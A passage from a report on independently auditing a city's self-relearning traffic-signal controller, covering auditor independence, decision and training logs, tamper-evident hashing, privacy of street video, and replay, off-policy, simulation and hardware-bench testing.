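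Vendors can reasonably object that their training methods and code are valuable, and that an auditor may also work for a competitor. The city can address these concerns with a secure room, where the auditor examines code and parameters on a computer with no internet connection and takes away only notes and results. Casper, Ezell and colleagues also suggest secure research environments to give auditors deep access without releasing a model. The auditor should sign a confidentiality agreement and agree not to work for competing vendors for a fixed period.

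The vendor may check outgoing material for trade secrets but should not decide what counts as a finding. For example, a finding that the new policy can leave a pedestrian waiting for four minutes describes a danger to the public, even if the formula behind the policy is secret. If the parties disagree, an independent lawyer or engineer can decide within a few days.

The confidentiality terms also need an exception for danger. EU trade secrets law protects people who disclose secrets to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in the public interest. An AI system that has become more dangerous through ordinary relearning may involve none of these, so the contract should require the auditor to report any immediate danger to the operator and the responsible authority, and state that such a report never breaches confidentiality.

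Privacy matters most for video and for journey data that could identify someone. For most audits, roadside software can convert the video into anonymous paths and speeds, then delete the footage. But these records can't show whom the system failed to detect, because an undetected person has no recorded path. To check for missed people, the auditor needs a small sample of the original footage, with restricted access and a deletion date.

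EU law makes some of these tests harder for outsiders. Checking whether cameras miss wheelchair users, for example, may require processing data about disability, which has special legal protection. The law now allows providers and deployers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that no other party may access the data, which, read literally, could exclude an independent auditor. The city may have to run the test itself, with the auditor designing it and checking anonymous results. Another option is to stage crossings with consenting volunteers.

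Operators of control networks worry instead that any new connection can give an attacker a route into the signals, and that an auditor's report may describe weaknesses nobody has repaired. A one-way link almost entirely removes the first risk. It usually relies on a data diode, which has a transmitter on the control network's side and only a receiver on the auditor's side, so data can leave but no command can return. The auditor sends queries to the separate test copy, and the operator withholds details of weaknesses from the published report until it has fixed them.

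A one-way link and a secure room address objections to giving an auditor access, but neither ensures that the vendor provides the right version of the system. The link doesn't prove that the data are complete or genuine, and the room helps only if the vendor provides everything the auditor requested.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the vendor for future work has a reason to be lenient. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the EU's wider system of conformity assessment because private assessors have contracts with the providers they assess. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which supervises assessors, so they know the system well but also have a stake in it.

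The strongest evidence on payment comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others check some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made several changes at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

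If the city pays the auditor, the auditor no longer depends on the vendor, but the city also has reasons to want a favorable audit. The officials who chose the system may not want to hear that it has become more dangerous, and such a finding could expose the city to claims from injured people. If the traffic department selects, pays and can dismiss the auditor, the auditor may be as lenient with the department as it would be with a vendor.

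A better arrangement is for the vendor to pay for the audit but not choose the auditor. The European Union has done this for certain systems under the AI Office that require an outside assessment. The provider pays the notified body, which acts on behalf of the Commission. The procedure does not cover traffic signals, but a region could copy it by charging vendors a levy and having a public audit office assign the auditors.

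Where no such office exists, the elected council can appoint the auditor for a fixed term, such as four years, with an agreed budget. The auditor should report to the council, sell no other services to the city or the vendor, and be removable only for stated reasons. A second auditor could repeat a sample of the tests each year, for example at four randomly chosen intersections in a network of 40. This would cost far less than a second full audit, and the first auditor would not know in advance which results the second would check.

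## What the audit logs must record and how to trust them

A contract can entitle the auditor to every log the system keeps, but the logs must also record which version of the system made each decision, what inputs it had, why it chose as it did and what happened next. The auditor needs this information to investigate a crash or a rise in near misses. The city should decide what to log before the system goes into service, because missing information can't be added to old records later.

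### One signal decision

In the illustrative network, each intersection could write one record a second, even when the lights don't change. The table shows a record from the simplified policy described earlier, which gives each waiting pedestrian a weight of 11.9 and skips the pedestrian green if more than 11.9 cars are queuing. All values in the table are illustrative.

| Field | Example | Bytes |
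|---|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | 08:14:07 UTC, clock error below 0.05 seconds, record 29,648 of the day | 16 |
| Intersection and versions | Intersection 17, policy 31, camera software 3.1, settings file 9 | 20 |
| Sensor inputs | 12 cars queuing, one person waiting to cross for 41 seconds | 64 |
| Sensor health | Camera 3 blurred, all others normal | 12 |
| Options considered | Skip the pedestrian green (score 12), include it (score 11.9) | 40 |
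| Choice and its probability | Skip, probability 1 | 8 |
| Limits that intervened | None | 4 |
| Human override | None | 4 |
| Outcome | Lamps stayed green for cars. The 90-second rule gave the pedestrian a green 48 seconds later | 32 |

The outcome isn't known at 08:14:07, so the system has to write it into a later record that refers back to this one. Each record therefore reserves 32 bytes for the results of earlier decisions.

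All the equipment needs to keep the same time. Clocks in cheap electronics are commonly wrong by 20 parts per million, or about 1.7 seconds a day. An error of that size could make a driver who entered on yellow appear to have run a red light. Cabinets can correct their clocks from satellite signals or a network time server.

Every record must include the versions of the policy, the camera software and the settings, because a weekly update can fail at one cabinet and leave the network running two policies at once. It must also include sensor health, because a count of zero pedestrians can mean that nobody is at the kerb or that the camera can't see them.

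The scores only partly explain why the policy made its choice. To check them, the auditor can load the stored snapshot of policy 31, give it the recorded inputs and see whether it chooses the same option. If it doesn't, the record is incomplete or a different version was running. The log must also record the policy's internal state at the time if it remembers earlier cycles, and the random number it used if it sometimes chooses at random. The logged probability can also help the auditor estimate from old records how another version would have performed.

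The policy skipped the pedestrian, and a fixed rule outside it supplied the green after 89 seconds. Without the field for limits, that wait would look like an ordinary result that met the requirement. If the rule intervenes 50 times in one week and 400 times in the next, the policy has worsened, even though no one has waited longer than 90 seconds. For each override, the log must record the reason and the name or role of the person responsible. Otherwise, an auditor may credit the policy with good results that staff achieved by switching it off.

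### One learning step

The weekly relearning needs its own record linking each policy to the data that produced it. The figures in this example are also illustrative.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Data used | Network records from 6 July to 30 August, without two days of camera faults (about 187 million records), plus separate pedestrian counts |
| Learning settings | Reward function 4, training program 2.7, random seed |
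| Parameters before and after | Location and digital fingerprint of the snapshots of policies 30 and 31 |
| Change in behaviour | Largest change in the average green of any phase: 2.1 seconds |
| Tests run | 500 simulated scenarios and a 48-hour shadow run, with every result, including failed attempts |
| Approver | Name, time and reason for approval, or the automatic rule that gave it |
| Installation | Time at which each of the 40 intersections began to use policy 31 |

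The record should include failed attempts because a vendor could train 20 candidate policies and submit the one that happened to pass. The auditor would judge that pass differently if it followed 19 failures. If a program approves the new policy automatically, the record should also name the person who set the program's thresholds.

### Controller event logs

Many signal controllers already produce detailed logs. *A Methodology and Case Study*, from the US Federal Highway Administration, describes these high-resolution data as a digital record of controller events, such as a change from green to yellow. Each entry consists of a time, an event code and a parameter, usually the number of a phase or detector. *Indiana Traffic Signal Hi Resolution Data Logger Enumerations* (Sturdevant, Overman and colleagues, 2012) defines the codes and gives times to the nearest tenth of a second. Code 90 means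 that a pedestrian detector has switched on, and code 21 means that the walk signal has begun. If the first appears at 08:13:26.1 and the second at 08:14:55.0, the pedestrian waited 88.9 seconds.

The format is now well established. The National Academies' *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) reports that the list grew from 45 codes in 2008 to 117 by 2019. An update by Li, Hainen and colleagues (2020), which has the same title as the 2012 list, made minor changes to three codes. The National Academies also report that controllers must support this type of logging to comply with version 3 of NTCIP 1202, a US communications standard for signals.

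Before cities had such logs, they mostly kept averages or nothing. Bullock (2026), in *Traffic Signal Management*, contrasts about 500,000 events a day with the fewer than 500 average values that typically reach a traffic management centre, where staff rarely archive them. An average pedestrian wait of 35 seconds can hide one person's four-minute wait.

Automated signal performance measures are reports that software generates from these events. The Utah Department of Transportation's open-source version includes pedestrian delay, the share of cars that arrive on green, and cycles in which a queue fails to clear. It also sends "watchdog" alerts about suspicious patterns. For example, if a side street keeps getting its maximum green time at three in the morning, its detector is probably stuck and reporting a car that isn't there. Such faults can be common. A Georgia dashboard for central metropolitan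 Atlanta, reproduced by the National Academies, shows detector uptime of 84.6 per cent.

Auditors can also use the logs to see how a timing change affects drivers' behaviour. In one study described by the National Academies, researchers used stop-line detectors to count vehicles entering on red and checked the method against video. When the side street's share of the cycle rose from 20 to 24 per cent, red-light running fell by about 34 per cent. The video check is essential because some detectors cannot distinguish dangerous entries from legal right turns, as the crash study described earlier found.

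### What event logs lack for learning controllers

The Indiana codes record what the controller did but little about how a learned policy reached its decision. The 2012 list has codes for new splits, including those set by an adaptive system, and for manual control, but none for the policy version, the options considered, the probability of a choice or a learning step. An auditor could see that a phase became three seconds shorter without knowing whether heavier traffic or a new policy caused the change.

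The controller logs no event for some changes. Sturdevant and colleagues define a code for a skipped phase, but the controller doesn't log it when someone removes the phase from the configuration. If the pedestrian green comes automatically in every cycle, the controller doesn't log a pedestrian's request. The controller logs detector events after applying any delay or extension, so they aren't raw sensor readings. When the controller's clock is corrected, recording the size of the correction is optional, and the format has no sign to show whether the clock moved forwards or backwards.

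According to the list, the logged colours for overlaps, which are signals that stay green through more than one phase, follow the controller's programming and may also differ from the actual lamps. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence of what road users saw.

A city can keep the event log and store the decision and learning records separately, linked to it by time and intersection. The event format has unused codes, but most of its parameters are too small to hold a full set of inputs or scores. Keeping the old format also lets the auditor compare a learning controller with the ordinary one it replaced, if the city began logging before the change.

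### Event logs and crash rates

Managing signals with reports from event logs is not consistently associated with fewer crashes. In the National Academies' crash study described earlier, the factors for six roads ranged from 0.80 to 1.34. The team left out 6 to 12 months around the switch to these reports so that the system's novelty would not distort the result. When planning the study, the team estimated that crashes on a single road would need to fall by 10 to 24 per cent before they could distinguish the change from chance.

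A calculation from the published standard errors shows that chance could explain the reductions on three of the roads. Chance is unlikely to explain two of the increases on the other three roads, and the third increase is borderline. The six roads together had 10.5 per cent more fatal and injury crashes than expected, with a standard error of 7 percentage points, which is compatible with no change.

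The differences between roads were larger than chance would explain, and roads run by the same agency had similar results, perhaps because of how each agency retimed its signals. According to the National Academies, the four roads with the most extreme factors, out of six, also had oddities in their crash data. The study therefore doesn't establish that the practice makes roads more dangerous either.

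Logs are useful to an auditor mainly as evidence. The National Academies note that agencies already use one report, which plots signal changes against detector events, to establish after a crash whether a vehicle ran a red light or turned across the path of someone crossing on the walk signal. Logs don't change the lights by themselves, but an engineer who uses them to speed up traffic may make a junction less safe.

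### Storage and retention

Records of this kind are cheap to store. Forty intersections that each write 200 bytes a second produce about 0.7 gigabytes a day (40 × 200 × 86,400 bytes). That is 124 gigabytes over 180 days and about 1.3 terabytes over five years, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

The EU AI Act sets a much shorter minimum. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the vendor and the operator. The Act specifies minimum fields only for certain biometric systems, so for traffic signals it leaves the details to the vendor. The vendor (Article 19) and the operator (Article 26(6)) must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

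The illustrative network has about 80 crashes in six months, and detecting a 10 per cent rise takes at least four years. A city that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the records of most of those crashes by the time the rise became clear. The city could argue that several years is the "appropriate" period for a system whose harms take that long to measure, but the Act does not settle the question, so the contract should set the period. Five years would match how long the vendor keeps the snapshots.

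The learning records, the daily totals and the logs from the half-hour around every crash should be kept longer, so that a later auditor can compare periods of eight years or more. Keeping that half-hour for all 40 intersections takes only 2.3 gigabytes for each year's 160 crashes.

A technical standard on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, may eventually give cities a common list of fields. It was a draft for comment in 2025, and in October 2026 the European Parliament's timeline listed no published harmonised standard on logging. Cities that sign contracts now should specify the fields they need, and can add a clause adopting the standard once it is final.

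### How to make tampering visible

The vendor or the operator usually holds the logs, and either may have reasons to change them after a crash. A few inexpensive steps can help the auditor detect later changes.

Checks that an audit log hasn't been altered depend on a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 32-byte hashes. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash.

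The simplest arrangement is a hash chain, in which the system calculates each record's hash from the record itself and the previous hash. If someone later changes the entry for 08:14:07, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes that follow. However, anyone who controls the whole log can change the entry and recalculate the rest of the chain, which takes an ordinary computer seconds for a day's records.

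To prevent this, the city has to deposit a hash with a party that neither it nor the vendor controls. A Merkle tree lets one hash cover the whole day's records. The system hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains.

Suppose there are four records, A, B, C and D. The system hashes each of them, combines the hashes of A and B into one and those of C and D into another, and combines these two into the root. To prove that C belongs to the set, the city gives the auditor C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, and then combines that with the combined hash of A and B. If the final result equals the deposited root, C has not changed since the deposit.

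The illustrative network writes 3,456,000 records a day. Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, and 22 rounds are enough because 2²² is about 4.2 million, so the proof for one record needs about 22 hashes, or 704 bytes. With a chain, the auditor would have to process every later record of the day. The tree also lets the city prove one record to a court or an injured person without handing over the rest.

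The outside party might be the auditor, another city or a commercial time-stamping service. It receives 32 bytes a day, which reveal nothing about the traffic. Using two outside parties is safer, in case one loses its copy or colludes with the vendor.

Even with daily deposits, someone with access has 12 hours after a noon crash to alter the records before the system calculates the root. Hourly deposits reduce this to an hour at most, and each hour's proof needs only 18 hashes. The cabinet could also deposit a root immediately whenever the conflict monitor trips or staff report a crash.

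### False and missing records

These safeguards cannot show that a record was true when the system wrote it. If a camera fails to detect someone at the kerb, the system will record an empty kerb. If the vendor's software labels policy 31 as policy 30, the hash will protect the wrong label. In both cases, the auditor would learn only that nobody had changed the record later.

A matching hash also can't prove that the log is complete, because it doesn't cover records the software never wrote. Writing one record per second helps, because each intersection should then produce exactly 86,400 records a day. If only 86,000 arrive, 400 seconds are missing. An ordinary event log has no expected total, so an hour with no events can look the same as an hour when the logger was broken.

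The auditor can often find the reason for a gap by checking whether the controller answers a test message, known as a ping. The National Academies describe a method from Indiana that combines this with checking whether the controller's data are arriving. A controller that answers but sends no data probably has a wrong setting, such as logging switched off. One that neither answers nor sends data is offline. If data arrive from a controller that doesn't answer, someone may have uploaded them by hand, and the auditor should find out who and why.

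Separating the logger from the software it monitors also helps. A small city-owned computer in the cabinet could read the detectors and lamp circuits directly and calculate its own hashes. The vendor's software would still have to supply the scores and probabilities, but any false report of the lights' colour would contradict the city's record.

### How to check logs against other sources

The auditor can check the logs most directly with its own cameras. In the illustrative network, it could film four randomly chosen intersections for a week without announcing which ones. Software could then compare the start of every green in the video with the log, across 26,880 signal cycles. A constant two-second difference suggests a clock error. Differences at only one crossing suggest a wiring or configuration fault.

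The same video can reveal people whom the system missed. If the auditor's cameras identify 480 pedestrians at one crossing and the log contains requests from 432 of them, the system missed 10 per cent of the people the auditor saw. The true share may be higher, because both sets of cameras could miss someone in dark clothing at night. A heat-sensitive camera or a person counting at the kerb would help, since they are less likely to miss the same people as the system's cameras. If the sample is large enough, the auditor should also calculate the share separately for children, wheelchair users and people crossing in the dark.

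Conflict monitors, which work independently of the timing policy, can provide further evidence. Many store each fault along with the signal sequence just before it. The auditor can compare these records with the controller's log, especially for overlaps. Monitors usually have limited memory, so the city should collect their records regularly instead of waiting for a serious fault.

Vehicle data can provide a wider check on traffic. In June 2026, Washington DC's transport department (DDOT) announced performance measures based on data from connected vehicles for more than 1,600 signals, after a year's pilot at more than 50. Such data could show that cars are stopping far more often at a junction where the controller has logged smooth traffic, but the data cover only some vehicles and no pedestrians. According to DDOT, the supplier, Flow Labs, also sells signal optimisation, so a city shouldn't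 use Flow Labs' measurements as the only check on signals the company has optimised.

Auditors can check whether the logs are missing serious harm by comparing them with police and hospital records. Police reports give the location and the vehicles involved but often omit minor injuries and falls by cyclists. Hospital records describe injuries in more detail but may not include the junction. Combining the two gives a fuller count than either alone. A health authority can do this internally and release only totals to the auditor.

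The crash time in a police report may be an estimate, and the signals could have changed several times within a minute. The National Academies describe how researchers narrowed down each crash time by looking for abnormal detector patterns, such as a lane that suddenly stopped moving. An auditor can do the same, but should confirm the time with video or a witness where possible, because a stalled van may leave a similar pattern.

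### Washington's plan for roadside monitoring

Washington DC plans independent monitoring of this kind for another adaptive technology, autonomous vehicles. DDOT's *District Department of Transportation Seeks Vendor Applicants for Autonomous Vehicles Observation Zone* describes a pilot of three to six months at two intersections on M Street, with $50,000 for the company that supplies the sensors. *Washington DC deploys AI to monitor AVs* (Thorpe, 2026) reports that the city chose AIWaysion, which will work with Parsons Corporation and install its roadside units from January 2027. The units will track the vehicles' paths with cameras and software.

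The equipment must not rely on transponders inside the vehicles, so the city can observe them without the operators' cooperation. The city will also collect the same data on human drivers as a baseline. Two universities, rather than the sensor company, will analyse the results. A signal auditor could copy all these arrangements.

The city also asked for three behaviours that the equipment can recognise reliably and unambiguously. It gave right turns as an example and near misses as a counterexample. Choosing such behaviours makes the measurements easier to verify, but a count of right turns gives little information about danger. DDOT asked applicants how quickly they could add behaviours that residents raise during the pilot. For traffic signals, a sensible first set might be how long people wait at the kerb, crossings on red and vehicles that block a crossing. Near misses could follow once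 the auditor has tested the software against human observers.

The plan is a useful design, but it has produced no evidence yet. *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 a council committee rejected a bill to allow driverless taxis in the city, so the sensors may have fewer autonomous vehicles to observe. Roadside sensors also can't identify which software version made a decision, so an auditor who films a four-minute wait still needs the system's log to connect it to a particular policy.

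### Street video and privacy

Video takes up far more space than the decision log and contains far more personal information. If each of the 40 intersections had four cameras recording at 2 megabits a second, the network would produce about 3.5 terabytes a day, roughly 5,000 times as much as the log. The footage would also show who visits a clinic, a mosque or a political meeting. Keeping all of it for five years would be hard to justify under European data protection law, which limits personal data to what is necessary for its purpose and requires deletion once that purpose has ended.

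The city can set a different retention period for each type of material. For example, it could delete ordinary footage after 72 hours and the sample used to look for missed pedestrians after 30 days. It could keep near-miss clips for a year, with faces and number plates blurred, and crash clips until any legal claims have ended. A 72-hour period gives staff time to save crash footage if the police report the crash late, although some injured people will come forward after that.

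The city can keep anonymous paths for longer, but removing faces doesn't always make a path anonymous. If a path begins at the same front door at 7:40 every morning, a neighbour may recognise the person. The city can reduce this risk by cutting off the parts of each path outside the junction, rounding the times in any published data, and giving each path a new random number so that nobody can connect one day's journey with the next. Washington's rule against reading number plates is a useful model because it prevents leaks of identity by not collecting it in the first place.

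Deleting footage need not weaken the protection against tampering. The Merkle tree can contain the hash of each video clip instead of the clip itself. When the city deletes the footage, the hash remains and the tree still matches its root. If the city keeps a clip for a court case, it can use the hash to prove that nobody has edited the clip since the deposit. Blurring a clip produces a new file with a different hash, so the city should record both hashes and who made the change. The permanent log should not contain names, card numbers or other direct identifiers.

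Residents also need to know that the cameras exist. In the EU, large-scale systematic monitoring of public places requires a data protection impact assessment before it begins. The city can publish this assessment along with the camera locations, the retention periods and a list of who may view the footage. The city should also rule out other uses in advance, such as fines for jaywalking, because people who expect a fine may avoid the filmed crossings and make the auditor's measurements less representative.

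## Testing a live system without endangering the public

The audit log records how one version of the policy handled traffic. To learn how another version would have handled the same traffic, the auditor has to run both, and should start with recorded data, where a bad version can't hurt anyone. Testing then moves towards live traffic in steps, and a version that fails one step doesn't go on to the next.

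### Replay of logged inputs

In a replay, the auditor loads a snapshot, runs it on the logged inputs and records its outputs. Once policy 31 has reproduced its logged outputs, the auditor runs policy 32 on the same inputs and lists every record where the two policies' outputs differ. At 1,000 queries a second, replaying the illustrative network's 3,456,000 daily records takes just under an hour.

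Replay quickly lists the decisions that changed. For the weight that fell from 12.1 to 11.9, the list would contain every logged case of one pedestrian facing 12 cars. The auditor can sort the list by crossing and time of day, then watch the video of the cases that look dangerous.

The main difficulty with replaying logs is that a controller's choices change the traffic it must handle next. At 08:14:07 in the sample log, policy 31 skipped the pedestrian green. If policy 32 had included it, the pedestrian would have crossed and a few more cars would have queued. But the next logged record still has the pedestrian at the kerb and the shorter queue, so the replay tests policy 32 on traffic that policy 31 created. Total waiting times over a replayed day therefore don't show what would have happened under policy 32. A harmful version can even look good, because the old version keeps clearing queues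 that the new one would have let grow.

### Off-policy evaluation

Statisticians can partly correct for this with off-policy evaluation, which uses records of one policy to estimate how another would perform. The standard method gives more weight to records that the new policy would have made more likely:

estimate = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / n

Each record is a series of consecutive decisions, G is its outcome (such as the average pedestrian wait), and w is its weight. The analyst calculates w by dividing the new policy's probability of making each logged choice by the old policy's, then multiplying the ratios.

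Suppose each record contains one decision. The old policy skipped the pedestrian green 80 per cent of the time, and the new policy would skip it half the time. A skip then has a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and an inclusion has a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If people wait 70 seconds on average after a skip and 20 after an inclusion, the average wait under the old policy was 60 seconds. The estimate for the new policy is 0.8 × 0.625 × 70 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20, which is 45 seconds.

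The method fails if the log lacks these probabilities, or if the old policy never took an action that the new one would take. The policy in the sample log always takes the option with the highest score, so its choice has probability 1 and the alternative 0, and no weighting can show what would have followed the alternative. The vendor could add some randomness, for instance by taking the second-best permitted option in one cycle out of 20, but that would be a small experiment on the public.

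Long records make the estimate unstable. At one decision per 90-second cycle, an hour and a half at one intersection contains 60 decisions. If each has a probability ratio of 1.1, the record's weight is 1.1⁶⁰, or about 300. If 999 other records each have a weight of 1, this record supplies almost a quarter of the total weight. By a common measure, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, the 1,000 records carry about as much information as 18 equally weighted ones. For the whole network, the same hour and a half contains 2,400 decisions, and at the same ratio the weight would have 100 digits.

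Analysts can cap the weights, but the estimate then undercounts the situations that the new policy would make more common. The method works better for questions about short periods, such as whether a pedestrian gets a green within two cycles, because two ratios of 1.1 multiply to a weight of only 1.21.

### Shadow runs

For a shadow run, the new version needs a separate computer that has no connection to the lights. If the policy remembers earlier cycles, the test software must update that memory with what the real lights did. Otherwise the memory will soon contain signals that the lights never showed.

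A shadow run can reveal faults that don't appear in a tidy log, such as readings that arrive late, a program that slows down after 30 hours, or a camera format that the new release can't read. The auditor should also count how often the minimum times or the 90-second rule would have overridden the new release's decisions.

The 48-hour run in the sample envelope covers 76,800 signal cycles. If none is faulty, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below about one in 25,600, but only for traffic like that of those two days. A run on a Tuesday and Wednesday would not test the system in Saturday night traffic, for example. High agreement with the current version can also be misleading, because 99 per cent agreement still leaves 384 cycles a day in which the two versions differ, and all of those could be at one crossing outside a school.

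A shadow run has the same weakness as replay, since the old version still determines the traffic. A longer run covers more kinds of traffic but doesn't remove the weakness.

### Simulation calibrated to the city

In a simulator, the new version's decisions affect the traffic it has to handle next. The auditor fits a model of the streets to traffic counts, queues and travel times from some weeks, then checks it against data from other weeks. The simulated pedestrians also need to behave like local ones. For example, the share who cross on red after waiting 30, 60 or 90 seconds should match what the auditor measures from video. The auditor then runs the old and new versions on the same simulated arrivals, and repeats this many times with different random seeds.

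The most convincing way to check a simulator is to test it on a change the city has already made. If engineers lengthened a green light last year and pedestrian waits rose by six seconds, the simulator should predict an increase of about six seconds. If it misses that effect, it isn't ready to predict the effects of untried changes, even if it matches ordinary traffic.

Simulation can reveal queues that spill back across several junctions, but it's much worse at revealing crashes. SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, turns would-be collisions into emergency stops, so *Sim2Signal* counts near-crashes instead, and only those between a vehicle and the one ahead of it. Its simulated traffic includes no pedestrians.

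The auditor should avoid testing the policy in the simulator the vendor used to train it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that evidence from a simulated evaluation depends on the evaluator's independence and on how well the simulated conditions cover real ones, and that optimisation can favour actions whose results a model predicts too optimistically. For example, if the vendor's simulator lets cars start moving half a second too soon, a policy may learn to use green lights that are too short for real traffic, and a test in the same simulator would not reveal the problem.

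Two traffic simulators can give different results even after careful calibration. *Sim2Signal* matched two simulators on ten networks, using the same layouts, demand and signal settings, but average travel times under the same learned controller still differed by 0.3 to 19 seconds. The largest difference was on a network of seven intersections in Ingolstadt, where one simulator gave 64 seconds and the other 83. A 5 per cent improvement in one simulator is therefore very weak evidence of a real improvement.

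The choice of measure also matters. The team first scored fairness between approaches mainly by how evenly they were served. A policy that caused gridlock scored higher than a fair one because it served every approach equally badly, so the team had to add a penalty for waiting time.

### The gap between simulated and real performance

Learned controllers often do very well in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports simulated queues 46.3 per cent shorter than under fixed timings, and 34.4 per cent shorter than with signals that respond to vehicles by simple rules. In a six-week street trial, Traffic-R1 shortened average queues by about 9 per cent compared with manual control. The systems, streets and comparisons all differ, so these figures don't measure the gap between simulated and real performance, but they are a reason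 not to assume that a simulated improvement will be as large on the street.

*Sim2Signal* measures the gap more directly by training controllers in one simulator and testing them in a second that stands in for the real world. Its learned controllers performed worse under faulty sensing, delayed commands, restricted phase changes and different driving behaviour. The table gives average travel times in seconds in the second simulator for one of the two learned controllers. In the noise condition, sensor readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. In the failure condition, each lane's detector has a 50 per cent chance of reporting zero for the whole hour.

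| Network | Learned, no fault | Learned, noise | Learned, failures | Max pressure, noise | Max pressure, failures | Fixed timings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, 1 intersection | 127 | 1,107 | 2,499 | 130 | 972 | 183 |
| Ingolstadt, 7 intersections | 83 | 334 | 750 | 98 | 107 | 107 |
| Cologne, 1 intersection | 55 | 56 | 102 | 68 | 116 | 114 |
| Tempe, 1 intersection | 151 | 163 | 155 | 160 | 401 | 198 |

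In Bullhead City, the learned controller was the best option without noise, but noise made it six times slower than fixed timings. In Tempe, losing detectors barely affected it but badly slowed the simpler max-pressure rule. Fixed timings don't use sensors, so these faults can't affect them. Each result comes from a single random seed, and a different set of failed detectors could change the figures considerably. Even so, the broad pattern is that a learned controller's performance under a fault depends heavily on the road network, so a good result from another city is weak evidence.

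Detector faults are common enough to test for. *Sim2Signal* cites a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors in which a quarter reported no data and the rest missed 29 per cent of their measurements on average.

If a vendor claims to have trained a policy to handle noisy readings, that claim needs a test on the network that will use the policy. In Bullhead City, training on randomly corrupted readings cut travel time under noise from 1,107 to 142 seconds. But at a single intersection in Ingolstadt, where noise had done little harm, the same training raised travel time under noise from 40 to 95 seconds.

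Unusual demand can also undo the gains. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) found that adaptive control reduced delays by 11 to 31 per cent across different traffic movements, compared with well-tuned conventional signals. A controller trained on one pattern of origins and destinations handled similar patterns well but did worse when traffic came from very different directions. The study did not test sensor failures.

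For the illustrative network, the auditor should repeat the most important scenarios with each camera switched off in turn. With four cameras at each intersection, that means 160 versions of each scenario. Testing only random failures may never reveal that a whole intersection depends on one camera.

### Controller hardware on a test bench

On a test bench, the release build sends its commands to the same model of controller used on the street, while a simulator supplies the traffic and responds to the controller's outputs. *Microscopic modeling of traffic signal operations* compared this setup with a simulator's built-in imitation controller. The two gave similar results for basic timings but behaved significantly differently in advanced operations, such as switching between signal plans. An auditor who relies only on the imitation may approve behaviour that the real controller won't produce.

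*Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Zhang, Zachár and colleagues, 2026) describes a test bench for algorithms that choose signal phases in real time. Its software checks each request for conflicts, sends it to a commercial controller and monitors the lights until the change is complete, dropping any new command that arrives in the meantime. If the expected change doesn't appear in time, the controller stops responding or the simulation keeps falling behind real time, the software stops sending commands until a person or another program starts a recovery procedure.

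A policy trained where lights switch instantly may not allow for dropped or delayed commands, and delay caused the largest typical losses in *Sim2Signal*. The auditor should request forbidden changes, send two commands at once, slow the computer and unplug the cable, checking what the lamps do each time.

The auditor should also test every pair of phases, which means 28 pairs for eight phases, because the conflict table itself may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues write that a 1 in their table marks a conflict, and that phases in the same ring (a sequence that runs one phase at a time) always conflict. Yet the table has a 0 for phases 1 and 2, which share a ring, and a 1 for phases 1 and 5, which the standard layout allows to run together. The values are probably reversed only in print, but if a city copied them into a controller, its safety check would allow conflicting phases and block compatible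 ones.

Electricity engineers test controllers and protective relays the same way. According to *Simulation-based Validation of Smart Grids* (2017), this exposes the equipment to a wide range of conditions with less risk than tests on an actual network. In both fields, the bench equipment is usually clean, correctly wired and set to the right time, so passing doesn't mean that a 15-year-old cabinet on a wet corner will behave the same.

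### Tests of the learning process

All these tests examine an existing policy. When a network relearns every week, the auditor also needs to know what kind of policy it might learn next.

The auditor can make several identical copies of a snapshot and train each on different data with the vendor's own training program. Recorded data are enough for one round of learning, but several rounds require a simulator because each week's policy affects the next week's data. The auditor should first train the copies with the release test off to see how each would turn out, then repeat the training with it on to see whether the test stops the bad ones.

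The table uses illustrative figures to show possible results for copies of version 1 after eight weekly rounds. The sample envelope limits changes to 3 seconds a week and 6 seconds from the approved baseline.

| Data given to the copy | Largest weekly change | Furthest from the baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, five random seeds | 1.4 s | 3.8 s | Stays inside the envelope |
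| A festival weekend | 2.7 s | 4.5 s | Stays inside and recovers within three weeks |
| A camera that reports no pedestrians and no fault | 1.2 s | 9.6 s | Leaves the envelope in week 6 |
| A month of roadworks | 2.9 s | 8.2 s | Leaves in week 3 and doesn't return |

The camera fault produces the most worrying result. The vendor leaves out days with known camera faults, but this camera reports no fault, so its data enter the training set. The policy then gives pedestrians a little less time every week, and no single change comes near the weekly limit. The auditor can ask the vendor to compare the camera's counts with the separate pedestrian counts before training, then repeat the test.

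The roadworks test whether the copy recovers after traffic returns to normal. If it doesn't, it has probably settled into timings that produce the data used to justify them. Using several random seeds helps separate such effects from chance differences between training runs.

The auditor should also check that the release test catches defects. One way is to submit a policy with a deliberate defect, such as ignoring a single crossing after midnight, without telling the staff who run the test. If the defective policy passes, a week without failures is not evidence that the system is safe.

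These experiments show only how the process responds to disturbances their designers thought of. The results apply only to the training program, reward and data filters used, so the experiments have to be repeated for a new training program.

### Testing the fallback plan

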